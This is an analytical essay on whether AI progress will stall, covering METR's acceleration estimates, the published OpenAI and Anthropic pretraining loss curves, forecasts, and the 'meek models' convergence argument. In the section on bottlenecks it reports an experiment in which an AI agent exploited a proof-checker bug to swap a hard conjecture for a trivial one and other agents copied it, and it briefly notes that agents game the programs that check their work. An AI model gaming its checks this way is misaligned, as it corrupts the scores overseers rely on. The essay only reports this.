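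Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If methods supply 60% of progress and training compute supplies the other 40%, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total while compute keeps growing at its old rate. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding those methods, labour has to become about seven times as productive (2.7 squared).

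Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes this argument with a range of 4 to 9. She guesses that the requirement is now about 10, since harder ideas would have raised it. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and people judge their own productivity poorly.

If Cotra is right, new ideas are already so hard to find that ten times the labour only doubles progress, and AI would have to keep making researchers faster just to hold the new pace. The METR result is therefore compatible with steep diminishing returns, because AI labour may have grown fast enough to offset them.

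Tadepalli thinks the calculation leaves out an important factor, research compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from research compute. Splitting METR's 80% according to the exponents in Greenblatt's model would credit 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra research compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

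Tadepalli admits that the weak point is the assumption that extra compute costs the same however much a lab uses. Anthropic had to buy the extra chips in a shortage or take them from training and paying customers. But AI's share gets back up to 80% only if that cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which seems steep. Anthropic's total spending on compute can't settle whether the cost rises that fast, because it doesn't show how much went into experiments.

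The answer affects what we can learn about limits from METR's result. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, in which more researchers achieve little without more chips. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if some of the best methods only appear at larger training scales. But his argument assumes that growth in labour sped up and growth in compute did not. If Tadepalli is right, compute growth sped up too, and freezing Anthropic's computing budget would remove a good part of the acceleration.

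## Did pretraining already stall between 2023 and 2025?

For almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI barely improved at pretraining, yet its models got much better. Outsiders could only guess at this until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal that labs agree on common limits. Kaplan published the equivalent curve for Anthropic on 4 December. Labs normally keep these figures secret because rivals can use them to judge how good a lab's data and methods are.

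### What people believed in 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that there was no wall. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

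The loss figures show that both men were partly right. Sutskever was right about pretraining at OpenAI, and his claim held for another year. But two months before the Orion reports, OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which scored well above GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested 13 base models, which had been pretrained but had not yet gone through RL, on the same sample of its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. A model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

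These losses are measured on code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so they are about half the 1.8 used as an example earlier and can't be compared with it. The table combines losses from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic computes its own version of the index, which differs from Epoch AI's by a point or two on these models.

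| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code | ECI, Epoch AI | ECI, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 118.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 125.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.3 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.2 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 146.8 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | – | 176.4 |
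| Unreleased model | – | 0.732 | – | – |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the break doesn't depend on it. The exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll.

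The first line makes the early period look steadier than it was. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.09 in four years, but 0.08 of that came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by less than 0.01. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, in December 2025.

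GPT-4.5 is the exception. Its loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which fits the disappointed reports about Orion. The scaling law also predicts a smaller gain. OpenAI then went back to base models with a higher loss for the rest of 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, one of the 2026 models, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the fall in loss in early 2026 only returned OpenAI to the level it had reached a year earlier.

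If we count only record lows, loss fell by about 0.017 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and by about 0.067 a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The decline still accelerated, but by about fourfold, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

### Capability kept rising

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI's scores are closer together, at 128 and 147, but their uncertainty ranges are still far apart. If every 5 points correspond to a doubling of the length of task an AI agent can complete, o3 can complete tasks 13 to 21 times longer than GPT-4o can.

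*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of this gain to RL, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also says that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its loss.

The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its two successors, released over eight months in 2024 and 2025, all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse on Anthropic's version. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss shows roughly the least it can do, not the most.

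This is good evidence that a stall in pretraining need not become a plateau, but there are two reasons for caution.

The first is that OpenAI's capability nearly stalled too, until RL arrived. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored only 2.5 points higher, well within the uncertainty of both scores. If OpenAI had found nothing to replace pretraining gains, the pessimists of November 2024 might now look right.

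The second is that the switch to RL seems to have brought a large one-time gain, followed by slower progress. OpenAI's best score rose by 18 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3. Over the next eight months, from o3 to GPT-5.2, it rose by about 5 points, a rate of about 8 points a year. That rate is rough because both scores are uncertain by several points.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a similar number. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on new text and fitted a line that predicts the ECI score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. So a little over half of their progress came without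 better text prediction, and a complete stall in pretraining would have roughly halved the pace.

Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over fully to the leading labs, especially if pretraining really stopped and the labs put everything into RL. In that case, they might find more gains from RL or run into diminishing returns sooner.

### How solid is the 2024 acceleration?

The best ECI score of any lab's models began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October.

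Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to each of four measures of capability. It then checked how well each curve, fitted only to earlier results, predicted the following six months. Three of the measures showed a clear acceleration: ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

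The fourth measure, built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs have not used RL to target that kind of task. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the headline figure probably overstates how general the acceleration was.

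A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the spacing of scores on an index like ECI depends on modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. ECI and the time horizon may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. But Epoch AI put WeirdML on a similar scale with a similar statistical model and got a straight line, so the method doesn't create an acceleration by itself.

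The acceleration also differed between labs. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break occurred only at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had its own break of about the same size in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores mostly support the claim about 2024. OpenAI's best model gained about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and 15 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's gained about 11.5 a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

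On this reading, the lab whose pretraining was flat sped up more because it turned to large-scale RL first. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later speed-up came from the same turn to RL. If so, AI help with research, METR's main explanation for Anthropic's recent speed, explains less of it.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so a Claude model's 0.25 can't be compared with a GPT model's 0.76. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The table shows some of the points that 机器之心 reports, with scores from Anthropic's version of the index. The article dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but the table uses November, when Anthropic announced the model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

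| Model | Date | Loss | ECI, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

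Anthropic's loss stalled for eight months, across the three Sonnet models, rather than for years. It had fallen by 0.034 in the 15 months after Claude 1, and by April 2026 it was another 0.029 lower.

Loss fell less steeply in 2026 than 机器之心 describes. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, it fell by about 0.020 a year. Among released models, it then fell at a rate of 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, which is hardly an acceleration. Counting the unreleased model raises the April-to-November rate to 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

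METR reached a similar view when it updated its analysis, according to Techkoll. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's curve had been so flat before. So the long stall may have had more to do with OpenAI than with pretraining in general. Two companies are a small sample, and Google, the third leading lab, has published no curve.

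### Why OpenAI's loss stalled and then fell

The stall might not be real. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test text.

One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss is an average per token. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 predicts it with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 910 ÷ 950, or about 0.96. A newer model would have to predict the file better than GPT-4 to get the same average loss.

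If OpenAI did not correct for the change in tokenizer, the graph could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that change would not explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3 or fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Ord's other objection is that OpenAI measured loss on code, which would exaggerate the drop in loss in 2026 because recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov tested his 19 models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's graph, because Ivanov's models came from other companies.

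The small test set also matters less because every model is tested on the same text, so a hard sample is hard for all of them. Noise could easily account for the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3, but it is much less likely to explain the fall of 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Measurement problems may have distorted the timing and size of the break, but they probably didn't create it.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) calls this common knowledge and says it should be the default explanation until a better one appears. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud came very close to the break METR found in February. With its pretraining problems solved,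 OpenAI could apply a backlog of ordinary improvements and then use computing power it had not been able to use well. gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which left time to scale up further, since large runs usually take three to four months.

The scaling law gives a rough check on whether a backlog could be big enough. Effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, so two missed years would leave an unused gain of about 225-fold. The increase in effective compute OpenAI needed to get from GPT-4o's 0.904 to the unreleased model's 0.732 depends on the floor for this particular code, which outsiders don't know.

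| Assumed floor | Gain in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 36-fold |
| 0.6 | about 220-fold |

This calculation uses an exponent of 0.155, which was fitted to other text and may not suit code. But unless the floor is above 0.6, two years of normal progress arriving late would be enough to explain the whole drop without a breakthrough.

By the same calculation, with a floor of 0.6, GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o was worth slightly less than a doubling of effective compute. OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind either model, but Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's lead to its size. Such a small gain from a much bigger model is what we would expect if the attempt to scale had failed.

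Failure can't be the only explanation, because OpenAI also had a choice. By February 2025 it had a base model with a loss of 0.876, yet GPT-5.2, which it released ten months later, had a loss close to GPT-4's. A larger model costs more to run for every customer and every RL attempt, and RL was bringing bigger gains at the time. Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued. On this view, it was just boring work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix, while RL got most of the attention. This fits GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026 well, but it's a generous description of the two years in between.

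The remaining explanation is that AI systems sped up the research. The timing is plausible, since METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. But Anthropic's researchers rely heavily on AI too, and their loss curve bent much less than OpenAI's. If AI help were the main cause, the two curves should look more alike. According to Lorica, Pachocki also says that a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing to the discoveries, could come as soon as 2027. AI probably helped OpenAI work through its backlog faster, but the backlog explains more of the break.

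### Why the benchmarks did not jump in 2026

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should show up in other measures. METR expected a break in the trend at about the same time but found none in ECI or in its own combined score, the METR Capability Index.

In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a possible reason, as Techkoll reports. A model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how much it gains from writing more tokens before it answers. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they find useful, so better use of those tokens can raise scores even when loss does not improve. The note suggests that the balance between the two abilities changed over time at OpenAI. On this explanation, RL taught the models of 2024 and 2025 to make much better use of long reasoning while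 the base stayed nearly unchanged. In 2026 the base improved quickly, and if gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time, scores would have kept rising at about their old rate.

This would explain the data, but it could explain almost any data, because nobody has published a separate measure of the second ability. There may also be less to explain than METR thinks. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models gained 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. On Epoch AI's version, they gained only about 5 points in the first eight of those months, up to GPT-5.2. If the two versions roughly agree on GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained about 22 points in the remaining 11 months, about three times the earlier rate, just as their loss began to fall. But the versions may not agree that closely, and a gap of a few points between them would remove much of the difference between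 the two rates.

A direct test would score OpenAI's models from GPT-4o onwards on the same benchmarks, with a fixed limit on the length of each model's output. If METR's hypothesis is right, scores under a tight limit should follow the loss curve, staying almost flat through 2025 and then rising steeply.

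## How likely is a general halt in the next few years?

People have been predicting a halt in AI progress since at least 2022. They have often been right that an input was running short or a method was yielding smaller gains. So far, none of these limits has stopped the best models from improving.

### Earlier predictions and what followed

In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that bigger neural networks were improving on the measures their makers chose without gaining real understanding. He expected them to stay unreliable until developers combined them with explicit symbols and rules.

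OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by nearly 60 points, almost three times the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Progress did not hit a wall, but Marcus has a better case on reliability. Today's models also run code and use proof checkers, which makes them look a little more like the hybrid he recommended.

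The next wave of press reports that scaling was reaching its limits came in November 2024. The muckrAIkers podcast episode *The End of Scaling?* collects the main ones, including Bloomberg's report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all struggling to build more advanced AI. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 support Bloomberg's report as it applies to pretraining, but both companies' models kept getting more capable in the meantime.

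In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS research conference that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet, and that pretraining as people knew it would end. He expected AI to keep improving through agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning did drive most of the progress in 2025.

The claim about pretraining has held up less well. *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm* notes that Sutskever later declared the age of scaling over, in a podcast interview released in November 2025. About three months after the interview, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster than before. This doesn't quite refute him, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the fall came from bigger runs and how much from better research.

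In January 2025, Elon Musk went further, saying that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened the year before (Rogelberg 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). Taken literally, this was wrong. Llama 3, one of the largest openly documented models of 2024, used no more than about a quarter of the good text on the public web. Six months later, Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, whose training run is the largest on Epoch AI's list.

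Even Tamay Besiroglu and Pablo Villalobos, who both worked on the best-known data forecast, differed in tone. Besiroglu told the Associated Press there was "a serious bottleneck", while Villalobos told Nature that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

### How much the record proves

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue that AI progress has so far continued past every predicted plateau. They treat a measured weakness as evidence about one model on one date, and list tests that researchers repeated on later models. On MLE-bench, which enters agents in machine-learning competitions, the top result rose from 17% to 64% in the 16 months to February 2026. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published results, the top result rose from 21% to 78%. Gusev and Bernal Neira say they cannot rule out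 a future plateau.

Their list probably makes the trend look stronger than it is, because people tend to rerun tests when they expect a better score. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for several tests on which agents had done badly.

A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of what the record is worth by itself. If something has not happened in n years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens within the next m years is:

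chance = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/8 (38%) chance of a halt in the next three years if we count the four years since Marcus's essay, and 3/18 (17%) if we count the 14 years since 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition. The rule ignores everything specific to AI, so these figures are only a starting point. Still, a few failed predictions over a few years are only weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

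### What experts expected in 2026

The most prominent recent warning that scaling is reaching its limits comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel, whose 12 members included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel's reasons are that new high-quality data is scarce and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next gains to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

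The AI100 panel does not predict that AI will stop improving. It concludes that if the current pace holds, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

Evidence published since the AI100 report is mixed. Twelve days after the report, OpenAI released the curve showing its pretraining loss falling faster than at any time since 2022, which suggests that pretraining is not close to its limit. But Kaplan's account of how little compute went into training most Claude models of 2026 supports the panel's view that better methods now matter more.

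Stanford HAI, which hosts AI100, also publishes the yearly AI Index. The 2026 edition found capability "accelerating, not plateauing", according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. This is compatible with AI100's warning, because the warning concerns the inputs to training and the AI Index measures the results.

Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, lists nine sources of friction, from scarce data to slow regulation, but expects progress to continue under growing constraints. The newest models Kebande cites as signs of a slowdown are from 2024, so the paper offers little evidence about progress since then.

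### Limits beyond data, compute and ideas

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, covers a longer period. It lists seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop AI progress from human-level ability to far beyond it. Three of them are limits on data, limits on money and physical resources, and the growing difficulty of research.

By one estimate, chip research has become so much harder that keeping up the historical pace of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, a lab whose effective compute grows tenfold a year could run 18 times as many of them at the same cost after about 15 months, though their experiments would still take time to run.

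The method itself may also be a bottleneck. Large neural networks trained on stored data may never become reliable enough, whatever developers add to them. Genewein and colleagues note that each new generation has reduced known flaws, such as made-up facts, but say it's unclear whether this will continue.

They also describe an "abstraction barrier". Models learn from concepts that people have already worked out, and may not be able to form new ones. A model trained only on science from before Newton, however much of it there was, would probably never discover quantum mechanics. If this is right, models could quickly approach the edge of human knowledge and then advance only as fast as physical experiments allow.

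Developers also need to score a model before they can improve it, and scoring gets harder once the model outperforms its examiners. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Some agents tried to report it, but others copied the trick, so training on the resulting scores would have rewarded cheating.

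The last bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or an agreement among companies. Competition between countries makes one less likely, but the idea is no longer far-fetched now that Pachocki has published OpenAI's loss curve as part of a proposal for common limits.

Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether any of these would cause a plateau lasting years or only slow progress. They add that AI as a whole could keep advancing even if individual models plateaued. If compute kept growing, developers could run millions of copies of a human-level model, and organised groups of them might do things that no single copy could.

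### Scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, consider all four plausible:

| Scenario | What the best AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with detailed prompting and review |
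| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all mental work |

The stall scenario rests partly on some experts' view that models mainly memorise and recombine their training data. If that view is right, capability would reach a ceiling that more data and compute could not raise at a reasonable cost. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers dispute this view.

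The scenarios do not come with probabilities, and the experts consulted for them had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress to 2030. The evidence behind the scenarios ends in October 2025. Capability scores have risen substantially since then, so a plateau that began now would leave AI at a higher level than the stall scenario describes.

Other institutions also plan for a possible slowdown. In "Slow Burn", one of five scenarios in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. In the "Plateau" scenario of *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, a shortage of training data limits progress by 2026 and American investment stalls. Neither has happened, but the scenario also has AI agents learning to game the programs that check their work, which did become a serious problem.

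### Do benchmarks overstate progress?

The case against a plateau relies mostly on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. The comparison uses the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

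For the same models, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

Part of the gap may arise because an 80% success rate is hard to reach when some real tasks are impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If 15% of sampled requests are impossible, or too badly described for anyone to complete, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, so a large gap would appear even if the model were equally good at benchmark tasks and real ones.

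Naam's claim about growth is more relevant to whether progress will plateau. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than expected from the benchmark trend, so the gap between the two is widening. Impossible requests could explain this only if their share were rising. Four months at one company is weak evidence, and the horizon still grew. But if the pattern holds, progress in the work customers pay for is slower than the index scores suggest. That matters because disappointing revenue is one of the more likely reasons for growth in compute to end.

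### How the limits combine

If only one limit takes effect, progress should slow but not halt. Training text could run out while reinforcement learning kept improving models, and a lab with a frozen budget would still gain from better chips and methods. A general halt would require several limits to take effect at about the same time, so its probability depends heavily on whether reaching one makes reaching the others more likely.

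These probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that by the end of 2029 there is a 30% chance that human text runs out and nothing replaces it, a 30% chance that compute stops growing, and a 20% chance that methods, including reinforcement learning, stop improving. If the three are independent, the chance that all happen is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8%.

They are unlikely to be independent, because all three depend on money. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call doubt about future investment a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. Synthetic data and training environments cost a great deal, and researchers need chips to test new methods. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that funding for AI collapses, which makes each failure more likely:

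| Failure by the end of 2029 (invented figures) | Overall | If funding collapses | If funding holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text runs out and nothing replaces it | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Compute stops growing | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Methods stop improving | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| All three | 6.9% | 27% | 0.2% |

Each failure is as likely overall as before, but the chance of all three has almost quadrupled, from 1.8% to 6.9%. Nearly all of that 6.9% comes from the case in which funding collapses. If the failures were linked as strongly as possible and each stayed as likely overall, the chance of all three could reach 20%, the chance of the least likely failure.

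The link makes a general halt more likely but smaller setbacks less likely. The chance that at least one limit takes hold is 61% if the limits are independent and 51% if they are linked. In both cases a serious limit is more likely than not, and a general halt is unlikely. This may be why reports that scaling has hit a wall are repeatedly found to be partly true.

Some links instead make a joint failure less likely than the table suggests, at least while there is money to redirect. A shortage in one area pushes money and talent towards the others, as when OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning while its pretraining was stuck.

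A deliberate slowdown could halt progress without any technical failure. Assuming, purely for illustration, a 5% chance of one, independent of everything else, the chance of a halt would rise from 6.9% to about 12%. This could be the largest part of the risk for a forecaster who thinks the technical limits are weakly linked to each other.

The risk probably grows towards the end of the decade. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that training runs can still grow 100- to 400-fold, and that funding will mostly level off once they do, around 2029 to 2031. Analysts expect spending by the big cloud companies to flatten earlier, after 2027. Even on that forecast, the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.4-fold in 2027, so a halt before 2028 would probably need a sudden shock.

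## Would rivals catch up if the leaders stopped improving?

A general halt looks unlikely in the next few years, but if one came, rivals could close in on the leaders just by continuing their own work, as long as they could learn or copy what the leaders already knew. Three researchers at MIT have argued that rivals will close in even without a halt, because each extra dollar the leaders spend buys less improvement than the last. Their argument holds for only some kinds of capability.

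### The argument for convergence

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading lab with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. They assume that:

- both train on the same kind of text, and their loss follows the scaling law with an exponent of 0.155;
- cheaper chips and better methods raise the effective compute of both 3.9-fold a year;
- only the leader also raises its spending, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

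Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. The table shows each developer's excess loss, meaning its loss above the floor.

| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Leader's excess loss | Follower's excess loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 46-fold | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
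| 20 | 100 billion-fold | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 52 |

The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks for good. Both models are approaching a fixed target, the patterns in human text, and the leader gets so close to it that a further 14-fold increase in compute barely helps. Counting from GPT-2, which cost about $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid 2020s. But with the much smaller exponent from the 2020 scaling laws, the advantage keeps growing for nine or ten years.

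Gundlach and colleagues also tried letting the leader's spending growth slow or stop after five years, and the difference in loss hardly changed. In their model, stopping that growth would make little difference to competition because the leaders were already gaining little from the extra spending.

But the ratio in the last column of the table increases over time. After 20 years the follower has 52 times as much excess loss as the leader, and the ratio is still growing.

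### Difference or ratio?

If two firms use the same methods but the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower's excess loss is 10^0.15, or about 1.41, times the leader's, with the exponent rounded to 0.15. If the leader's excess loss is 0.100, the follower's is 0.141.

If both firms then scale up a thousandfold, which takes about two and a half years at the recent growth rate of effective compute, each firm's excess loss falls to 1000^(−0.15), or about 35%, of what it was. The leader's excess loss is now 0.035 and the follower's is 0.050. The difference has shrunk from 0.041 to 0.015, but the ratio is still 1.41.

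If what matters is the difference customers notice, the follower has nearly caught up. At the start it gave the correct next token about 4% less probability than the leader did, and now it gives 1.5% less. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much ordinary text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. By that formula, the judge would have needed about 65 tokens at the start and would need about 180 now. A human reader would need far more.

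If customers care about the ratio of the two labs' excess losses, the leader's advantage has not changed. Suppose a long task fails if the model gets any step wrong, and the error rate per step is proportional to excess loss. At the start, the leader gets 1% of steps wrong and the follower 1.41%, so the leader can take 69 steps before its chance of success falls to half, and the follower 49. After the thousandfold scale-up, they can take 195 and 138 steps. The leader can still take 1.41 times as many, and its lead has grown from 20 steps to 57.

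In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues from the same MIT group call a measure "meek" if a follower on a flat budget eventually closes the gap on it, and "mighty" if the gap persists. They prove that every measure with a maximum is meek, because both firms end up near the top. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That function rises by only 18% when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 operations, and hardly any useful measure grows that slowly.

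Their best example uses METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and that a follower on a flat budget moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Both start level at GPT-4. Their constants give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader, one-hour tasks completed | Follower, one-hour tasks completed | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon |
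|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 83% | 49% | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 | 99.97% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

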